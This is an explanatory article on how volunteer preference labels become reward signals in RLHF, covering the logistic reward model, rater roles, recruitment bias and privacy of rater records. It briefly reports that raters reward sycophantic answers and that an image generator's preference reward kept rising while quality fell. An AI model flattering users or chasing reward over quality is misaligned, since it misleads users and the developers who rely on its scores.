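# Turning volunteer preference labels into reward signals without amplifying rater bias

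## From volunteer labels to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as explaining something clearly or writing a poem. Paid workers supply most of these judgements for the best-known language models. Volunteer raters supply them without pay when they contribute to open datasets, vote on public comparison sites, or click on the answer they prefer while using a chatbot. Each of their judgements is called a preference label.

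Volunteer labels are cheap and plentiful, and they often come from people who care about the question because they asked it themselves. But nobody hires, trains or supervises the raters. Some click without reading, and others read carefully but have tastes that the model's eventual users do not share. A model trained on their labels can pick up both problems. Throwing out labels that go against the majority would also discard sincere minority views, because they look the same in the data as careless clicks.

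### How a label becomes a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Third, they further train the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score highly.

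Suppose a prompt asks the model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers, A in three plain sentences and B in three paragraphs. A volunteer reads both and clicks A. The system stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The label is only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the other one, and that sometimes both are wrong.

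The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer together. To connect these numbers with clicks, developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every answer's score wouldn't change them, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself.

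Fitting the model means adjusting it until the observed clicks become as probable as possible. For each label the training procedure computes a loss,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and changes the model's weights to make the average loss smaller. If the chosen answer already scores 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger.

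If 100 volunteers compare A with B and 60 choose A, the average loss for a score gap d is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, at d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. A 90:10 split gives d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A unanimous vote has no finite solution because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

So the gap measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. Sixty people who slightly prefer A produce the same 0.41 as sixty people who find B insulting. Some labelling interfaces ask how strong the preference is (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model.

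In the last step, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can turn a 60:40 split in the labels into a policy that produces A-like answers nearly every time. This is one form of amplification, where a model favours one kind of answer more strongly than its labels did. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, but its loss has the same logistic form as the reward model's.

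Neither formula has a term for the rater. The sample code in Lambert takes in the chosen and rejected texts but nothing about the rater. Raj (2026) likewise observes in *PEBS* that the standard objective pools everyone's preferences and drops the index that identifies the annotator. The reward model is then trained to match a pooled win probability, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) define in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* as the average, over all raters, of each rater's chance of preferring one answer to the other.

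Very different crowds can produce that same average. In one crowd, every rater is torn and would pick A six times out of ten. In another, 60 people would always pick A and 40 would always pick B. Both crowds yield a gap of 0.41, but nobody in the second has a preference that matches it. Raj finds a similar problem with scores from 0 to 100, where people use the scale differently and the fit to the average rater matches no individual. Rater-specific models can recover some of what pooling loses, but only if the project recorded which labels came from the same person.

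### Where unpaid labels come from

Open dataset projects collect labels to publish them. A current example is compar:IA, which the French government opened in October 2024 because so little preference data exists in French. Visitors type whatever they like, read two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and vote; the site then reveals the models' names. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026. Participants receive no pay, badges or rankings. They need no account, which makes it easy to take part, but the only identifier the project keeps is a short-term session ID, so it cannot reliably tell fifty visits by one person from visits by fifty people. The licence is open, but answers from proprietary models, and from some open-weight ones, may be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training.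 OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote answers as well as comparing them, is an older project of the same kind.

Public comparison sites exist mainly to rank models. The largest, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), reports more than 10 million users a month and more than 82 million votes in total. The company has built a paid evaluation service around this unpaid work, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Votes cast to rank models now also train reward models. Arena describes doing this with millions of live votes, and warns that the votes are ambiguous because users value different qualities and a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones. Outsiders have little information about whose preferences the votes represent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, a 2026 paper,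 analyses a public release of about 136,000 Arena votes, but had to use the language of the prompt as its only clue to group membership because the votes are anonymous and include no demographic data.

Preference labels also come from feedback clicks inside products. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that the weakness of their clicks is the lack of any quality control. Users wanted an answer and have no reason to compare the responses carefully. The company cannot easily include test questions with known answers, because the users write the prompts. According to Lambert, whether a click is used to train a model or only to evaluate one depends on the application.

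### Which errors more labels cure

Labels from any of these places can go wrong in three ways, and collecting more of them cures only one.

Random error favors neither answer. Cai and Li model it by giving each user an attentiveness between 0 and 1, where a user at 1 chooses as a careful reader would and a user at 0 tosses a fair coin. If careful readers prefer A 70% of the time and half of all clicks are coin tosses, the expected split is 60:40. With 25 labels, chance alone puts the wrong answer ahead about 15% of the time; with 400 labels, that happens less than once in ten thousand. More labels therefore settle which answer is ahead, but however many are collected, the coin tosses still shrink the score gap from ln(7/3), about 0.85, to 0.41. This does little harm if people are equally careless about everything, since the answers stay in the same order. But if people are more careless about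 long or difficult prompts, the reward signal is weakest on those prompts.

Systematic bias is bias that many raters share or that the task itself produces. Lambert lists several known examples, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter people or agree with what they already believe. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. After 100 labels, the estimate is 60%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, the margin is half a point. The extra labels only make the estimate of the 0.41 bonus for length more precise.

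Composition bias arises when the people who label, or who label most, differ from the people the model should serve, even if no one makes a mistake. compar:IA is a plausible case because schools and universities use it heavily. Science and education account for about 32% of its prompt topics, and Termignon and colleagues expected a national digital-skills programme to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. In a made-up example, 80% of students prefer a step-by-step answer to a short one, compared with 40% of everyone else. Students make up 20% of the public, so 48% of the public prefers the step-by-step answer. But students supply 70% of the labels, so 68% of the labels favour it, and the reward model ranks the two answers the wrong way round for the public as a whole. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not change the 68%. Collecting more from underrepresented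 groups would help, as would giving more weight to the labels those groups have already supplied.

A recent project with Arena's image votes suggests that additional votes help less as the dataset grows. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, filtered out careless voters and poor prompts, fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to about 5 million votes, and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator. They repeated the training with reward models fitted to fewer votes, and had an AI judge compare each trained generator with the original. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, and 64.2% with the full set. The first tenfold increase in votes added 7 points, and the next fifty-fold increase added 3.5. These are single training runs, so the exact figures deserve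 some caution.

All of those runs also used separate rewards that checked the image against the prompt. When Ban and colleagues trained on the preference reward alone, its score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best version was about level with the original generator according to one AI judge (50.7%) and clearly worse according to another (41.7%). Their explanation is that votes capture general visual appeal but largely fail to reflect things like whether every requested object is in the picture. This is a systematic bias of the task, and it remained even with 5 million votes.

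People did prefer the generator trained with the full recipe, which scored 1202 in live voting on Arena, against 1133 for the original. But Arena's users supplied both the training votes and the test votes, so a taste peculiar to them would raise the score without being detected.

### An invented project for the calculations

Real projects rarely publish enough about their raters for a complete worked example, so the project and numbers here are invented. The project has 1,000 volunteers, 800 of them men, who make 50,000 comparisons. Fifty enthusiasts make 500 comparisons each, which is half the total. The other 950 volunteers make about 26 each.

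Half of the labels therefore come from 5% of the people. The 80% figure describes the volunteers, and the labels may be split quite differently. If all fifty enthusiasts were men, the 200 women would be a fifth of the volunteers but would supply only about 10.5% of the labels.

### What citizen science can lend

Citizen science is research in which volunteers do part of the observing or classifying, such as sorting telescope images of galaxies by shape. Its organisers have long worked with unpaid volunteers whom they never meet and who put in very unequal effort. To handle this, they show the same image to many people, mix in images that experts have already classified, and use patterns of agreement to estimate who is reliable. These methods carry over to preference labels up to a point. A galaxy has a true shape, whatever the volunteers think of it, and a better telescope could show who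 was right. Some comparisons between answers also have a right answer, for example when one gets a date wrong, but many do not. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer.

A preferred answer may not even have a true rank. Dong and colleagues give the example of three answers to one prompt, where two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent, when a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Removing careless raters would therefore not solve the problem. In a Bradley-Terry model, each two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle add up to about 2.08. Differences between real scores would have to add up to zero. If each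 pair has equally many labels, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although raters split two to one on each.

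## Deciding what a label should count as

Suppose 100 volunteers compare two answers and split 70 to 30. Before cleaning the data, the project has to decide whether the 30 were wrong. If they were, it may reasonably give their votes less weight or let an expert overrule them. If they just had different preferences, the same corrections would suppress opinions the project set out to collect.

Projects that don't decide what a label should count as still adopt an answer by default. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward modelling treats conflicting labels as noisy readings of one shared truth. When people really disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to applying a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose.

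### Three jobs a rater might be doing

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three models of the rater's role: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' standard to cases that the designers don't have time to judge. If the designers think a rater labelled a case wrongly, they have no reason to keep the label. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

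A label treated as evidence is a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because Anthropic let paid workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

If labels count as authority, raters have a say in how the system behaves because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature" and requires that they be a random or representative sample of the population and that the developer agree to be bound by their decisions. Volunteers usually aren't such a sample because they choose to take part. By Coyne's conditions, an open project can therefore collect opinions but can't present them as the public's decision.

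The table follows Coyne on expertise and skew, and works out what each role implies about error.

| Role of the label | What counts as an error | Should expertise earn weight? | Is a demographic skew a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Departing from the designers' standard | Only skill in applying that standard | Not in itself |
| Evidence about a fact | Getting the fact wrong | Yes | Only if it leaves out people with relevant knowledge |
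| Evidence about a community's views | Misreporting those views | Only skill in judging what others think | Yes, unless the raters are good judges of others' views |
| Authority | Misreading the question or clicking the wrong answer | No | Yes, because it weakens the raters' claim to decide |

A click made without reading is an error in every row.

The last column matters for the invented project, where 800 of the 1,000 volunteers are men. Under extension, this skew is harmless if the men apply the guidelines as well as anyone else would. For facts, it may matter a little, since the people exposed to a harm are often the ones who can foresee it, as Coyne notes. For a community's views, it distorts the answer directly. If 70% of women and 50% of men find a reply rude, the overall figure would be 60% in a population that is half women, but 54% among these volunteers with one vote each.

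The choice also determines which quality checks make sense. Gold items and agreement between raters are both useful only if there is a standard that raters can meet or fail to meet. Coyne considers these checks out of place when the aim is to record what a population wants or to give it a say. A project also can't combine authority with extension, because selecting raters who agree with the designers removes the independence that gave the raters authority. It can combine evidence with authority. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select jurors.

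### The same split on three questions

Suppose the split is still 70 to 30, but the prompt asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Answer A confidently gives the wrong figure, answer B gives the right one with some hedging, and 70 volunteers mistakenly choose A. If two of the other 30 are pharmacists, their labels should outweigh those 70, and the official leaflet should outweigh all 100 labels.

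Suppose someone asks for comments on a poem, and 70 of 100 volunteers prefer a warm reply to a blunt one. No reference source can show that the other 30 are wrong. Coyne leaves style largely to developers, who have a stake in their product's tone, so a developer could write "be blunt" into the guidelines and overrule the 70. But a developer might instead want whatever its users find polite, and Coyne allows developers to adopt the community's standard as their own. The labels are then evidence about users' views, and recording only that the warm reply won would lose the size of the majority.

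Coyne's political example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact that raters' votes can't change. On whether the chatbot should answer, Coyne favours authority, with binding input from the public. Historians would get extra weight on who won but not on whether to answer. The example is uncomfortable because a majority could vote for the chatbot to stay silent about a plain fact.

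### Two projects with opposite instructions

The volunteer project OpenAssistant gave its raters a standard to apply. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) prints the guidelines in full. Volunteers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, penalise replies that lacked proper warnings, and rank an honest "I don't know" above a false answer but below a correct one. They were not to rank replies by personal beliefs.

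In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe Community Alignment, a dataset from paid raters in five countries. Under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", they told raters to rely solely on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value.

A rater who strongly opposes eating meat might compare a reply that sets out two viewpoints with one that argues her side. Under OpenAssistant's guidelines, a reply to a user who wants an opinion should give at least two common viewpoints, so she should choose the balanced reply. In Community Alignment she should choose the reply she agrees with, so she would be correct to give the same pair opposite labels in the two datasets.

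OpenAssistant's instructions fit extension, but the reason for its method of combining rankings is different. Kilcher and colleagues used a voting method to merge several people's rankings because human preferences vary so much, although they had told volunteers to set some of those preferences aside. They use the word "democratizing" in their title, mostly to mean opening research data to more people, but a reader could easily think it means volunteers decided how the assistant should behave.

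In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much instructions change the way people label. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal feelings, another applied detailed guidelines, and a third got only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa (where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), was 0.20 for personal feelings, 0.78 for detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

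The short definition did no better than asking people how they felt. These were labels on single posts rather than comparisons, but the result suggests that a short definition may not help volunteer projects, which can't make anyone read a long document. Coyne expects that, given vague instructions, some raters will guess company policy, others will judge by an independent standard and others will vote for what they like. A comparison site that just asks which answer is better leaves raters free to do any of these.

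### Why pooling the two datasets goes wrong

Suppose 90% of raters say the balanced reply follows the guidelines better, but only 40% personally prefer it. The balanced reply then scores about 2.2 higher than its rival on the guideline question and about 0.41 lower on the opinion question.

If a developer pools the labels and a share w of them come from the guideline question, the balanced reply wins

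0.9w + 0.4(1 − w)

of the comparisons. With w at 80% it wins 80%, for a gap of about 1.39. With w at 20% it wins exactly half and the gap is zero. So the reward depends on how many labels each project happened to collect. Real datasets seldom contain the same pair, but a reward model generalises across similar pairs, so the same problem can arise.

Existing datasets seem to reward different things. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly preference labels favour various traits, with zero meaning no lean. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert votes, and 0.15 in PRISM, which recruited people from many countries. It scored 0.01 in general data from a public comparison arena. The prompts, answers and raters also differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the instructions. A project that combines datasets should at least record the question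 behind each label and train separate reward models where the questions differ.

### Objections

Real prompts don't come sorted into questions of fact and questions of value. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rate criteria for good answers to value-sensitive prompts. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. People wanted data from real trials, which someone can check. They also wanted arguments on both sides, no hint that poorer people are lazy, and serious attention to the risk that people would work less. *CoVal* concludes that people in such settings rarely judge correctness alone. However, the study deliberately used prompts where values matter, so it can't show how common this mixture is in everyday use.

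Coyne proposes splitting the judgement and giving each part its own pipeline, with suitable raters, instructions and checks. Even "helpfulness" can be split into qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. A small result in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) suggests that splitting can separate out the parts people agree on. Two people judged possible next moves for an AI agent. They agreed well on whether a move met a need the task had left unstated (about 0.76 after correcting for chance) but poorly on which move was better (0.24). This result is only an illustration, since it comes from two raters, with 56 items on the second question.

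Splitting a label into separate scores for accuracy and tone doesn't settle how much weight each should get. Coyne replies that a single reward already contains such a weighting, only hidden, and that developers can also ask whether the weighting calls for extension, evidence or authority. That seems right, but developers still have to make the hardest choice, which is how to set the weighting. Splitting also takes more computing power, as Coyne concedes, and in a volunteer project it uses up goodwill, because people who came to click once now face several questions.

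A deeper objection is that the designers decide what role raters play, write the questions and combine the answers, all without asking the raters. Coyne considers a version of this objection, that people who answer to the designers can't have independent authority over them. The reply is that organisations can hand over power they hold and then not interfere, as governments do when they create independent agencies. This shows that delegation is possible, but it doesn't give raters a say in what their role is.

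A developer can also ask the public for its views without delegating the decision. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It then adopted changes where the two disagreed. In Coyne's terms, the survey looks more like evidence than authority, because the company kept the final say. Coyne warns that a developer that claims to have given the public authority while keeping control can appear not to be responsible for harm when it still is.

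Coyne's June 2026 paper appears to have received no direct published reply, but *Position* (2026) criticises the broader idea that combining preferences makes a system's values legitimate. It points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and that aligning a system to aggregate preferences really means aligning it to whoever happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. Coyne can accept the first criticism, because Coyne's argument doesn't base authority on being right. The second is harder for volunteer projects to answer, because they have even less control over who takes part.

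### Sorting items before anyone votes

A workable rule, adapted from Coyne's advice, is to ask of each comparison what would settle a disagreement between two careful raters.

- If a source, a test or a calculation would settle it, the item is factual. Use gold items and give weight to relevant expertise.
- If the project's written guidelines would settle it, treat the labels as extension. Correct them against the guidelines, and publish the guidelines so that outsiders can object.
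- If a survey of some community would settle it, the item is value-laden. Name the community, keep the percentages and correct for who answered.
- If nothing would settle it, the item is also value-laden. The developer should either decide openly and take responsibility, or give a representative group a real say. Volunteers' votes can inform the decision, and the project should keep the sincere minority ones.

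Items should be sorted before the sorter sees the votes, because someone who has seen them will be tempted to call an unwelcome minority mistaken. When users write their own prompts, nobody can sort the items in advance, but the sorter can still work from the prompt and answers with the votes hidden. Having two people sort a sample independently will show which items are unclear. Raters should also know which question they are answering, particularly if they volunteered believing they would have a say.

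When an item is hard to sort, the project can try splitting it. For the basic-income prompt, someone can check the figures from past trials first, and volunteers can then choose between the answers that passed. If the item can't be split, the project should treat it as value-laden by default, keep all the sincere votes and leave it out of any score of rater reliability. This will leave some honest mistakes in the data, along with noise from people whose preferences shift from day to day. Collecting more labels can dilute random mistakes but can't restore a minority view that a filter has removed. The default is too lenient when a wrong answer could injure someone, as with the painkiller. Those items need a qualified checker, and if the project can't find one, it should leave them out of the preference data.

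## Recruiting volunteers and recording who they are

A project that treats labels as evidence about a community's views has to know who supplied them. Volunteers make this difficult because they recruit themselves. They hear about a project from a video or a teacher, then decide how much to do. OpenAssistant is the best-documented volunteer project, but even its figures on who took part are unreliable.

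### OpenAssistant and its 270 survey answers

In 2023, Kilcher and colleagues released a dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 volunteers worked on it. Each quality rating scores a single message for a trait such as humour or helpfulness, so it is not a preference label. The preference labels came from a separate task, in which a volunteer dragged two or more replies to the same message into order. Other volunteers had written most of those replies.

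The project's volunteers were unpaid, but they earned points for each task, rose through levels, and appeared on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply as the assistant earned more than writing a prompt because it took more work. Many of the points for a reply came later, when other volunteers could raise the total by ranking the reply highly or lower it by voting the reply down. This probably encouraged careful writing, but it may also have taught people to write what the most active volunteers liked, which would have narrowed the range of replies before anyone ranked them. The project had no comparison group that earned no points, so neither effect can be measured.

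Even with points, the volunteers' preferences did not match the project's needs. So many people wanted to write opening prompts that the site ran a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. At release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consisted of a single prompt still waiting in that lottery.

A small number of heavy contributors produced a significant share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues expect the dataset to over-represent those people's values and interests. English was the most common language because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community. Publicity can also affect which languages a volunteer project collects. Spanish was prominent too, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and new contributors arrived in waves around YouTube videos about the project.

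The organisers surveyed volunteers through the project's channel on Discord, a chat service, and received 270 answers. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues warn that this method favours people who used Discord and were active at the time, and that active contributors were more likely to answer. Yet when they discuss the dataset's limitations, they give 89.1% as the male share of "the annotators", not of the survey respondents.

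The 270 respondents were about 2% of the volunteers and chose to respond, so the error could be much larger than the 4 points or so expected from a random sample. If 70% of the other volunteers were men, the true share of men would be 70.4%, and the survey results would be the same. Over 95% of respondents were glad to have contributed, which is unsurprising among people who were still following the project's chat.

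The bias towards active people could even be useful. If the busiest contributors were the most likely to answer, the survey may describe the people who provided most of the labels better than it describes the volunteers as a whole. To check this, a project has to link each person's survey answers to their contributions.

### What newer sites know about their voters

The French site compar:IA has had more unique visitors (over 300,000) than votes, so the average visitor casts less than one vote. About 89% of its prompts are in French. The site does not ask for age, profession, education or location, and Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from reweighting the votes to match the population. They believe their users are disproportionately people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that recruiting through schools and institutions reinforces this.

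The compar:IA site offers no individual rewards, but it does appeal to a common purpose. At one point its home page showed 226,277 votes towards a goal of 300,000, with a message that visitors' votes would help less-resourced languages. Termignon and colleagues take the lack of explicit incentives as a sign that people take part spontaneously, but that is doubtful for a pupil whose teacher opens the site during a lesson. More than 1,400 people have registered for materials to run group workshops with the site, and workshop participants may attend for reasons unrelated to AI.

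Descriptions of Arena's voters mostly rest on impressions. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' paper on the platform, anticipated that users would mainly be hobbyists and researchers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, describes them as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters, again without a survey. The company, then called LMArena, listed groups ranging from enthusiasts and students to "everyday users" on its website, but gave no percentages.

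These descriptions may also be out of date. LMArena reported that its community grew more than 25-fold in one year, and by January 2026 Arena counted over 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In Caoui's data, maths and coding fell from about 25% of English-language comparisons in summer 2024 to 17% in spring and summer 2025. Among ChatGPT users, the share fell from 12% to 5.1% over roughly the same period. Arena's prompts have become less technical, but they are still more technical than ChatGPT's. A prompt's topic is weak evidence of who wrote it, though, since a teacher and an engineer can both ask for help with a spreadsheet.

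Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, nevertheless tells voters in *$100M in eight months* that they are "guiding AI towards your values" and compares taking part to democracy. This may be a good way to motivate people, but Arena can't know whose values the votes reflect because it has not measured who votes.

### Unequal effort in citizen science

Citizen science projects have better records. Allf and Larson (2025), in *The role of intrinsic motivation in sustaining citizen science participation*, followed a volunteer programme at a large American company. The programme had 13,425 volunteers, almost exactly as many as OpenAssistant. Employees gave 31,143 hours to 49 projects in just under three years through SciStarter, a website that lists citizen science projects. The median volunteer gave one hour, and 62% contributed only once. The top fifth gave 64% of the hours, and one person gave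 381 hours.

Recruiting through an employer brought in different people, and about 85% of those surveyed had never done citizen science before. The table compares the employees with SciStarter's usual volunteers and the US population, using Allf and Larson's figures.

| | Company volunteers | Usual SciStarter volunteers | US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 88% | 58% |
| Women | 55% | 69% | 50% |
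| Graduate or professional degree | 28% | 53% | 14% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 18% | 17% |
| Works in science or technology | 62% | 48% | 7% |

The company programme matched the population more closely on race, gender and education, but less closely on age and occupation. A second recruitment route can correct some imbalances while worsening others, so a preference project should check all relevant groups before concluding that the route has made its volunteers more representative.

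Balanced recruitment doesn't guarantee balanced labels. After adjusting for other characteristics, Allf and Larson found that Black volunteers gave about 25% fewer hours than White volunteers.

These demographics also come from a survey, which covered about 3% of the volunteers. But Allf and Larson used email addresses to link the answers to participation records, so they could check how respondents differed from volunteers overall, a check that the OpenAssistant survey lacked. Among respondents who had taken part in a project, 38% had contributed to several, compared with 27% of all volunteers.

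Zooniverse, the largest platform on which volunteers classify research data, has the same inequality. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone does the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person does nearly everything. Across 63 projects, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.94 in the first 100 days. Supernova Hunters, which released a small batch of new images each week, had the highest figure. Volunteers who could return promptly did most of the work, and they were mainly men over 65. In a sample of five astronomy projects, page views came mostly from men, while those for five ecology projects were more evenly split, although gender was known for only about half of the users. A project's subject and timetable therefore both affect who does the work. A preference project that releases comparisons in small batches could favour people who are free on a particular day.

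### Points, credit and obligation

Volunteers' motives are linked to how much they do. Allf and Larson asked employees to score their reasons for taking part from 0 to 10. Interest, enjoyment and belief in the work averaged 7.8, while guilt, duty and encouragement from colleagues averaged 4.3. Each extra point on the guilt, duty and encouragement scale went with about 4% fewer hours. People with higher scores for interest gave more time, but that link was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for background and experience. The full model explained only about 11% of the variation in hours, so motives don't reliably predict who will stay.

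Rewards can go together with better work. In Aivelo (2024), *How Do Age and Attitudes Affect the Quality of Data*, Finnish school students recorded rat footprints on plates, and researchers checked their counts against photographs. Data quality was higher where students volunteered and received extra credit, and where teachers helped. But the teachers decided how to organise participation, so the better results may reflect something else about those classes. Students more interested in the environment were more accurate, but those who liked biology as a school subject were less accurate, so enthusiasm is evidently a poor stand-in for accuracy.

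Both studies concern how much people did or how accurately they did it, not whether people who come for points prefer different answers from people who come out of curiosity. Labels on value-laden comparisons can't be checked by recounting, as footprints can, so a change in preferences caused by the incentive could be mistaken for sincere opinion. A project could test this by showing a leaderboard to a random half of its visitors and comparing how the two halves label the same pairs. It would also have to track who leaves, because a leaderboard might change the labels by driving some people away.

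Free access to many models gives people an incentive to use the comparison sites Arena and compar:IA. Hiding the models' names until the vote keeps reputations from influencing the choice, but it also gives curious visitors a reason to vote before reading the answers. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their users may not read both answers carefully.

### What payment bought in PRISM

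A project that can pay participants has more control over who takes part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a site where people do online studies for pay. Participants earned £9 an hour and took about 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to roughly £15,750 before any platform fees. They talked with 21 language models and rated the replies.

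In the UK and the US, the researchers matched participants to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, balanced by gender where possible, with quotas to keep countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. They also asked each person for six conversations, so heavy contributors couldn't shape the data as they did in OpenAssistant. This limit may matter as much as the demographic quotas. A volunteer site could set a similar one, but only if it can recognise returning raters.

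The result still "skews White, Western and educated", in Kirk and colleagues' words, and everyone in it speaks English. The researchers could only fill their quotas with people already signed up to Prolific, who outside the UK and the US are concentrated in Europe and North America. The two census-matched samples also tilted the whole dataset towards two Western countries. Even those samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this.

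PRISM's advantage over the volunteer projects is that these gaps are visible. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a profile of the rater, so someone who disagrees with the sampling can choose a different subset of raters and run the analysis again. Every demographic question has a "prefer not to say" option, and people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. Kirk and colleagues later sorted those descriptions into broader categories for analysis.

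### What to record with each label

A volunteer project can keep a smaller version of the same record. The table lists five items, the privacy risk of each, and a way to reduce that risk.

| Item | Use | Privacy cost | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable pseudonymous rater ID | Counts people instead of clicks and follows each rater over time | Links everything a person typed | A new set of random IDs for each public release |
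| Recruitment route | Compares people who came through a school, a video or a search | Can reveal someone's school or employer | Record only the type of route |
| Motive | Separates curiosity from duty, credit or free access | Can expose pressure from a teacher or manager | One optional multiple-choice question |
| Demographics | Measures who is missing and allows reweighting | Exposes sensitive facts, and rare combinations single people out | Broad bands, only for groups the project will analyse |
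| Time of the label | Reveals changes in raters or in the site | Outsiders can match exact times to other online activity | Publish only the week |

Old votes from Arena show why the ID and the time should be recorded together. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could say that both answers were bad instead of picking a winner. The share who did so averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

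Judging by dates alone, the rise in "both bad" votes could have come from harsher people joining. But Chen and colleagues also followed 24,508 voter IDs for a month or more, and within the same ID the share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Choices between the two answers were steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for reward models trained on comparisons. A project that also collects "both bad" votes should not assume that a "both bad" vote from 2023 means the same as one from 2024.

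Those voter IDs came from internet addresses, which only roughly identify people. A whole classroom can share one address, and one person can have several by using a phone and a laptop on different networks. The site had hashed the addresses, turning each into a fixed code. Hashing alone protects people poorly because a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type. Adding a secret value before hashing prevents this as long as the secret stays safe. A random ID stored in the visitor's browser avoids using the address and needs no account, but it is lost when the visitor clears the browser's data and doesn't carry over to another device.

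A stable ID also weakens other protections. Before publication, compar:IA uses a language model to look for personal data in each conversation and drops the whole conversation if it finds any, which removes about 5% of conversations. But a volunteer might mention a town in one conversation, a job in another and an illness in a third. Each conversation could pass the filter, but an ID that linked them could make the person identifiable. The log that Chen and colleagues used had voter IDs and times but no prompts or answers. The 2025 release that Caoui used had full conversations but no way to link a user's sessions. Publishing two such files, with nothing to link them, would support many analyses of raters without exposing a person's whole history.

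Publishing prompts also changes what people ask. Termignon and colleagues think users hold back confidential and work-related questions because the site may publish everything, leaving few examples of professional use. Volunteers therefore need to know before they start which parts of the record will become public.

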